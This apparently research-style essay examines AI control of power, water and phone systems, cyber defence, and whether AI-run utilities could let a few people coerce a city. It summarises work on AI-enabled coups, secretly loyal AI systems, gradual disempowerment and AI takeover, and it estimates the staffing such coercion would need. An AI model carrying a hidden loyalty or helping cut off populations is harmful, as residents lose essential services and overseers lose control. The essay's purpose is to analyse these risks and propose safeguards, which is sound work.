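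Some operators of industrial equipment have let AI control it directly rather than just advise staff. In 2016 Google began using AI to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 it let the system change the settings itself every five minutes. Local controls checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. The cooling used about 30 per cent less energy on average. Giving AI control is easier in a data centre than on a national grid, because one company owns everything in the data centre and a poor decision usually just wastes electricity.

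Water systems respond more slowly than power grids, which makes some automation easier. Several utilities have for years let software schedule their pumps so that tanks fill when electricity is cheap. If the software makes a mistake, staff may have hours to correct it before the taps run dry. The case for keeping a person in charge is stronger for water treatment, where mistakes can poison people.

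In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control. They told operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to be able to keep operating if the AI fails, and not to rely on language models for safety decisions. They also preferred that operators send data from the control system to the AI rather than give the AI access to the system. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity or water supply as high-risk, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

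Security is another reason for this caution, because an AI system with authority over breakers gives an attacker something else to take over or to mislead with false readings. If staff stop practising the work because the AI does it, the utility may also have nobody who can run the equipment by hand.

### What defenders have

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. AISI tried this on its research platform and found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers doubted that a routine review would have found it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project cost under £1,000. After OpenAI's tests, Astra also wrote reports on the flaws it had found, and fixes for them.

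Defenders who get the best private models a few months early have time to find flaws before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. But utilities can be slow to fix the flaws they find. An industrial controller may run for twenty years, changing its software can mean shutting down a plant, and some manufacturers no longer exist to supply updates. Faster discovery therefore helps software companies, which can update a browser overnight, more than it helps a rural waterworks, which may be left with a long list of known problems and nobody to fix them.

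Detection looks more promising. At the large Polish heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' file-destroying program when they tried to run it. In one set of Irregular's tests, Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in network attack simulations but only 52 per cent in evasion tasks. If that difference holds in real networks, staying unnoticed is harder for AI than getting in. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which should give a better idea of whether it does.

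Isolation is another old defence that still works if systems are actually isolated. The smaller Polish plant used a private mobile network, but a faulty setting let any device on it communicate with any other. CERT Polska found the same arrangement was common among similar organisations in Poland. Cutting every outside connection would be safer, but the utility would then need staff at sites it now runs remotely.

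Manual fallback limits the damage when everything else fails, because no software can stop a worker from closing a breaker by hand. The length of the outage then depends on the number of crews. Suppose a company has 20 crews, each of which needs an hour to reach and restore a substation. If attackers open the breakers at 50 substations, the crews restore all of them within three hours. At 500 substations, they need 25 hours. Attacking ten companies at once doesn't lengthen the outage at any of them unless they were counting on one another's crews.

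AI could make the attack on 500 substations more feasible, since it can do the work of many hackers. Keeping the power off would be harder. After the first attack, the power company can disconnect remote control and leave crews at the most important sites, as Ukrainian companies did, and the attacker can no longer reach the breakers. To keep a city without power for weeks, the attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's supply in 2016 may have tried to do this and failed.

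## Could AI let a handful of people coerce a population this way?

A hacker who opens a utility's breakers from outside loses control of them once crews close them by hand. Someone who owns the utility, or has seized it, can order the crews to stay home, but needs the staff to obey. In 1974 managers at the Ballylumford power station refused to work under soldiers, and in 2016 technicians at Türksat refused to help the Turkish coup plotters. If AI systems could run the control rooms, whoever commanded those systems would no longer need the staff's consent. A handful of people might then be able to cut off a city, announce their terms and restore service when the residents accepted.

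For that to work, all of these have to be true in the same place at the same time:

1. Residents depend so heavily on the services that losing them is worse than giving in.
2. A few points control the services.
3. AI systems can replace operators who might refuse.
4. Residents can't seize those points or get the services in some other way.
5. Deprivation makes residents comply, and doesn't make them flee, revolt or lose the ability to organise a reply.
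6. The controllers can keep their own services running.

If each of the six conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all six held would be only about 26 per cent. They aren't independent, though. For example, robots that could guard and repair equipment would both keep residents away from the controls and help the controllers supply themselves.

### Replacing people who might refuse

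In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required human support, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep working, and that advanced AI could remove this limit. They think sufficiently capable AI could let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

They describe three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and an army might then put that system into its robots without knowing whom they would obey. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion.

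The same reasoning applies to a power company, which would probably be easier to automate than an army because its operators already work largely at screens. Automation could also concentrate control. If fifty utilities used the same AI system to run their control rooms, a person who wanted to black out all their customers could take control of one supplier's software instead of having to persuade or replace fifty sets of staff.

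*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower version that needs no plot. It argues that states have stayed somewhat responsive to people because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that harms its security forces, or the communities they come from, too badly risks that those forces will overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Officers can also refuse particular orders. AI surveillance and policing would weaken both checks, and governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt them, such as saving money and keeping up with rivals.

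If machines do most of the work, people may come to live on payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Officials could cut off these payments too, and could easily do so one person at a time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining infrastructure that people need to survive. Such neglect wouldn't be coercion, because nobody would be demanding anything or offering to restore the service. But a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would lose less by cutting them off on purpose. Iran's blackouts cost its economy tens of millions of dollars a day, which gave the government a reason to end them.

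*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI would keep improving without interruption while people are disempowered, as this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh assume. That assumption looks particularly doubtful when a government controls people by cutting off essentials. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still make and install most of these. A government that cut off electricity to its cities for months could damage the economy that supplies its own machines.

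So far, AI mostly advises the operators of real power grids, and programs have run grids by themselves only in simulations. Even if a control room were fully automated, some people could still refuse to cooperate. Technicians maintain the computers the AI runs on, and the company that supplies the AI may be able to switch it off remotely, as SpaceX did with terminals in Myanmar. A coercer would need the loyalty of those people, but might need far fewer people than without AI.

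### Dependence and control

ERCOT's control room in Texas and Iran's state gateway company are evidence that a few points control these services, though water is a partial exception.

People also depend on these services, but some much more than others. Ukrainians with batteries, Cuban businesses with imported fuel and scam centres with their own generators all coped better than their neighbours. The people with the money and organisation to avoid the effects of a cutoff are often those whose decisions the coercer needs to influence. Even extreme dependence does not guarantee that the coercer will succeed, as the nine-month blockade of Nagorno-Karabakh showed.

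### How many people would it take?

The example below is a staffing estimate for such a plan in an imaginary city of one million people. Its numbers of sites, guards and crews are assumptions, chosen to show how the total changes.

The city has about 400,000 electricity customers, at two or three people per customer. If each feeder serves 1,400 customers and each substation has eight feeders, the city has roughly 290 feeders and 36 substations. Adding ten waterworks and pumping stations, five telephone exchanges or data centres, two fuel depots and two control rooms brings the total to 55 key sites. Each site has four guard posts, and each post needs five people for round-the-clock cover, so the city needs 55 × 4 × 5, or 1,100, guards.

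An ordinary occupation would need far more people. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the size of the population. He argues that the number needed depends on how many people must be protected or controlled, and has little to do with the number of guerrillas. The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. India had 5.7 members of the security forces per 1,000 in Punjab during its campaign against Sikh militants, and Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in both Malaya and Northern Ireland. At 20 per 1,000, a city of one million would need 20,000 soldiers and police, about eighteen times as many as the 1,100 guards.

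Quinlivan treats his cases as a guide to scale, not as proof of how many troops any place requires. The comparison also makes the smaller force look more capable than it would be, because the two forces would do different jobs. The forces he counted were there to make a place orderly enough for ordinary civil life, while the guards at the 55 sites would only stop people from reaching the equipment. They couldn't patrol the streets, arrest opponents, collect taxes or make sure residents kept an agreement. After Milosevic gave up Kosovo in 1999, tens of thousands of NATO-led troops still had to go in to secure it.

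A later study, *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, found that strategies aimed at the population need more troops than strategies aimed at enemy fighters, because protecting and coercing people takes a lot of manpower. Among operations abroad, those that relied on coercion needed more troops than those that tried to win people over. Someone coercing a foreign population could therefore need a very large force if they had to control the streets as well as the substations.

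The number of guards changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Sites | Posts at each site | Guards needed | Guards per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 275 | 0.3 |
| 55 | 4 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| 55 | 10 | 2,750 | 2.8 |
| 150 | 4 | 3,000 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 10 | 7,500 | 7.5 |

Four guards can't repair equipment or hold off a crowd, so a fuller plan for the original 55 sites would include repair crews, escorts to protect them, and a reserve to send wherever trouble breaks out. It would also need seven people at a time to run each of the power, water and phone networks. They would run power and water from the two control rooms, and the phones from one of the telephone exchanges.

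| Task | On duty at any time | Full roster |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding 55 sites | 220 | 1,100 |
| Repairs: 20 crews of three | 60 | 300 |
| Escorts: two for each crew | 40 | 200 |
| Reserve | 200 | 1,000 |
| Control rooms | 21 | 105 |
| Total | 541 | 2,705 |

Replacing the control-room staff with AI would reduce the number of people needed by 105, or about 4 per cent. The coercer would no longer have to worry about control-room operators refusing orders, but would still need 2,600 other people who might refuse.

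Those 2,600 would be thinly spread, with only four guards on duty at each site. The city would have 2,300 police officers of its own if it were policed at the American average. If the officers sided with the residents, they could overwhelm any site they chose. If they sided with the controllers, the coercion would depend on thousands of armed police, as it did in Kashmir.

Rotating the guards would raise the number of people needed. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets only twelve months at home between tours. On that schedule, a coercer who used guards from outside the city would need a pool of 3,300 to keep 1,100 in place. A larger area would also take more people. At the same ratios, a country of 30 million would take about 81,000, which is small for a national army but far more than a handful.

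### Could residents take the sites back?

In Moscow in 1993, a crowd of at least 10,000 broke through a cordon of riot police around the parliament building. A few hundred people could take a substation from four guards, and the reserve could reach only one or two places at a time. The crowd would need someone who knew which equipment was safe to touch, but the controllers would have just dismissed hundreds of workers who knew this.

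Armed drones could watch every fence and respond faster than guards in a truck. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay about how weapons affect who holds power, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that states may be able to produce weapons whether or not they have popular support. The essay notes that rulers used to recruit enforcers from a different ethnic group so that they would feel little sympathy for the people they policed. Autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose and would be hard to bribe.

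If drones replaced three of the four guards at each site, the guard roster would fall from 1,100 to 275. The drones would offset some of that saving because they would need mechanics, chargers, ammunition, radio links that opponents might jam, and someone to decide whom they may shoot.

If residents stayed away from the substations for fear of being killed by drones, the drones would account for much of whatever the city conceded. We would have to apply the test Pape used for air power and ask what the power cut had added. The controllers could threaten people with the drones without turning anything off.

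Residents could also sabotage the system without capturing anything. Power lines, pipes and cables run for many kilometres between the guarded sites, and officials in Northern Ireland in 1974 thought their lines too exposed to protect. According to the essay on weapons, individual hackers and saboteurs may still be able to disrupt large systems even where governments can ignore mass protests. Sabotage can prolong the residents' own outage, but it can also weaken the coercer, who needs electricity too and must be able to restore service when the city gives in.

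Grid software can already isolate a fault and reroute power automatically, but a person still has to drive out and splice the cable, so the number of crews limits how many faults can be repaired each day. If 20 crews each repair two faults a day, they can keep up with 40 new faults a day. At 50 a day, the backlog grows by ten every day, however good the software is.

Some services are easier to replace than others. A satellite terminal can replace a phone network for a few people, and a rooftop solar panel can charge their phones, but the panel can't run a tower block's lifts and pumps. In a dense city, the lack of alternatives probably favours the coercer for a few weeks. It matters less over several years, as Russia showed when it waited out the loss of Crimea's canal water.

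### Would the city give in?

Most evidence on long cuts is discouraging for a coercer. Shutdowns in Kashmir and Myanmar didn't produce surrender on their own, and most Ukrainians still rejected Russia's demands after four years of attacks on the grid. Milosevic did give in, but he was under heavy bombing and had lost Russia's support.

People can also respond in ways that don't help the coercer. They can leave, as many did in Kyiv in January 2026, or join protests, as people did in Cairo in 2011. A city that has been without water and communications for weeks may no longer have a council that can meet, agree to terms and get residents to honour them. Cutting off the phones makes this especially likely, because people can't negotiate without a way to communicate.

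#### Cutting off one household at a time

Household-level switching would remove the main weakness of an area-wide cut, which punishes the obedient along with the defiant.

AI might save the most labour in deciding which of the city's 400,000 electricity customers have complied. If a clerk can review 200 accounts a day, reviewing all of them daily would take 2,000 clerks, nearly as many people as the whole force in the table. A small staff might do the same work with software that could read camera footage, messages and payment records.

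Cutting off households individually could strongly affect whether residents comply. Suppose the software cuts off 90 per cent of the households that defy the order and mistakenly cuts off 5 per cent of those that comply. Complying then reduces a household's chance of losing power from 90 to 5 per cent. This reduction is the gap between p(C) and q in the earlier formula, which can be close to zero under an area-wide cut.

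But there would be many such errors. If 350,000 households complied, 17,500 would lose electricity anyway, and their neighbours would notice. Some defiant households would run a cable from next door or bypass the meter, and stopping them would take inspectors with the power to enter homes. Household switching also suits only some demands. A family can stay away from a protest or pay a fine, but it can't dissolve a parliament or hand over a province. Household switching would therefore be more useful to a government that wanted everyday obedience than to an outside attacker who wanted a political concession.

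#### Restoring service in stages

A coercer has the most leverage before carrying out the threat. Once the coercer has turned everything off, residents have already suffered much of the harm and started to adapt, and the coercer can threaten little more than a longer cut. Hosmer made a similar point about the bombing of Serbia.

The controllers could regain leverage by restoring service in stages. They might restore water after an initial concession, electricity for six hours a day after another, and phone service last. Each stage would let residents see whether the controllers kept their word and give them a service they could lose again.

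Staged restoration works better for a series of small demands than for one that would leave the target defenceless. Residents who hand over their weapons or their elected leaders can't easily get them back, whereas the controllers can switch the power off again in seconds. The deputies in Moscow turned down such a bargain in 1993, even though their lights had just come back on. Physical systems also limit how finely a controller can adjust the supply. A drained water network, for example, takes days to refill.

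### Could the controllers protect themselves?

People who blacked out a city they controlled would suffer many of the effects themselves, since even a barracks may share a power line with the surrounding streets. The authorities in Iran and Manipur soon restored some of the services they themselves relied on.

Installing generators, batteries and satellite links at their own buildings, or building a private network as Iran did, would help the controllers keep operating during a cutoff. They would have to do this well in advance, and a large network would take many years to build, which would give other people time to ask what it is for.

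AI makes this harder in one respect, because the controllers would also have to protect the system running the city. It needs a data centre, electricity to run and cool it, and a working connection to each of the 55 sites. If the computers are inside the blacked-out area, their generators depend on fuel deliveries. If they are elsewhere, the controllers have to keep long-distance links open while cutting everyone else's. If those links failed, the breakers would stay open or closed as they were, and nobody in the control room would know how to operate them.

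The controllers must keep their helpers and their helpers' families supplied or risk desertions. If each of the 2,705 people in the illustration lives with two others, that means supplying about 8,000 people. Household switching would make this possible, but it would also make each guard's home easy to find, because it would be the only one on the street with lights on.

### Do they need robots or soldiers?

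People who study how AI might take power disagree about whether it would first need robots. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate on a demanding version of this question between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty.

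Lee thinks infrastructure will need people on site for a long time. Machines may eventually do 99 per cent of a task, but someone will still have to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a floor to connect a fibre or work at a particular mine in Chile. These jobs are scattered around the world, so nobody could gather the necessary workers in one place. He also doubts today's robots, because their hands are much clumsier than a person's and they are expensive to maintain.

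Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. She is interested in a stage before AI is self-sufficient, when untrained people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't tolerate it. Cotra guesses tens of millions are needed to sustain AI now. If the number ever fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal in a takeover. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines, which Lee considers much less likely to happen soon.

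Other writers think robots or soldiers are necessary but expect them to arrive quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that superintelligent AI would at first be held back because it couldn't act directly on the physical world. He expects it to put its resources into robotics, converting car factories and building a robot economy within months. Military robots are also an important part of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenarios. The essay on weapons comes closest to treating infrastructure as a source of power in its own right. It suggests that control over automated infrastructure may become more important to states than taxes from a large workforce, but it also predicts robot soldiers.

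A coercer wouldn't need AI that is close to self-sufficient, because holding a city to ransom for six weeks doesn't require making chips or mining copper, and the coercer can buy spare parts from outside. Lee's figure of tens of millions therefore doesn't apply here. His point about the last 1 per cent still does, because somebody has to be at the substation when a part fails. In the illustration, that means at least the 60 repair workers on duty.

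AI guidance through earpieces could help a coercer considerably. The civilians whom the Turkish plotters took to Türksat couldn't work its equipment, and the British army thought it would need at least two years to train its own people for every vital job in Northern Ireland's power stations. An AI system that could look through a soldier's camera and tell him which valve to turn might cut that training time to weeks. Lee objects that much of what skilled workers know isn't in any manual, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, or that AI will learn by trial and error.

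Letting an AI system learn by trial and error on a live power grid is dangerous, because one mistake can black out the controllers along with everyone else. Training it on routine work looks more plausible, and would happen before any seizure of power. Experienced staff would correct the system for years, for ordinary commercial reasons, until it could manage without them. Anyone who then seized power could run the grid without persuading human operators to cooperate.

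### What could come before capable robots

Several steps don't require robots. Governments can already order internet shutdowns that a few engineers carry out. AI can help hackers get into networks, and in tests it has taken over a simulated industrial system. It could soon do much of the routine work in a control room, sort household accounts and watch for people who disobey. It could also direct untrained workers through earpieces, if the workers were willing or too frightened to refuse.

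Other steps need people on site, or robots that can do skilled work in unfamiliar places. These steps include mending lines, replacing transformers, closing street valves, stopping residents from wiring around their meters, and searching homes for generators or satellite dishes. Sites also need guards, but armed drones may take over much of that job sooner because a machine that shoots at anyone who crosses a fence is easier to build than one that can repair the equipment behind it.

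If weapons do arrive before repair robots, a small group may for a time be able to keep a city's power off much more reliably than it could restore it. That would be dangerous, but more useful for destroying or incapacitating the city than for coercing it, because the group's offer to restore power would be hard to believe. The group would still need repair crews to do so, and the crews could make demands of their own.

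Political conditions could also matter more than when robots arrive. A government that already has a loyal police force could use AI-run utilities to make that force more effective now. A small group without such a force would have to wait for machines that could replace the guards and repair crews, which might take decades by Lee's estimate.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to stop any one person or system from being able to cut off a large number of homes. A utility could require two independent approvals for a deliberate cut above a certain size, one of them from outside the company. It could also make the cut expire after a few hours unless both approvers renewed it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one secretly loyal system couldn't control everything. Governments would then have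 more systems to secure and maintain.

Divided control has to allow for real emergencies. In February 2021 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered huge power cuts within an hour of declaring its highest emergency level, and the grid still nearly failed. A rule that made operators wait for a judge could have caused a complete collapse. Operators could instead act at once and justify the cut afterwards. Other control rooms could check some of their claims, such as a claim that frequency was falling, because frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid. A claim that one local line was overloaded would be harder to check.

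Manual fallback lets people take physical control of the equipment. It needs switches that remote software can't override, paper diagrams that match the equipment, and staff who practise. Keeping one trained person at each of the imaginary city's 36 substations around the clock would take 180 people, which few utilities would pay for in ordinary times. A smaller group of travelling crews would cost less but take longer to restore power. Either way, utilities should count these people as a security measure when they calculate the savings from automation. Requiring repair robots to take orders only from an operator on site would sacrifice some efficiency, but it would keep a person involved who could refuse.

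Operators also need a legal right to refuse. Telenor objected to the shutdown in Rakhine but carried it out anyway. A law could protect engineers from being fired or prosecuted if they refused to disconnect people without a published order from someone with the authority to give it. It would work only where courts were independent enough to enforce it, so a country would have to pass it well before a crisis.

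A general right to stop work would include refusing to supply people, so it could let a few staff coerce a city themselves, as the power workers did in 1974. A right only to refuse to cut people off would be narrower and much safer.

If AI takes over the operators' work, its designers could try to build in a similar refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones. An AI operator could refuse to cut off a district as punishment, or at least alert a regulator. But such safeguards have been fairly easy to defeat so far, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights can train the refusals out. The designers would also have to teach the system to tell punishment from an ordinary emergency even when the person giving the order lies about the reason for it.

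Reducing people's dependence on central supplies helps protect them from both outside attackers and their own government. Water tanks, batteries, solar panels and local generators give people time to organise, repair things or leave. Ukraine has been installing such equipment because of Russian missiles, but it would work equally well against a cut ordered from Kyiv. Richer households tend to buy it first, so a city that wants to protect everyone would have to install some in clinics, schools and blocks of flats at public expense.
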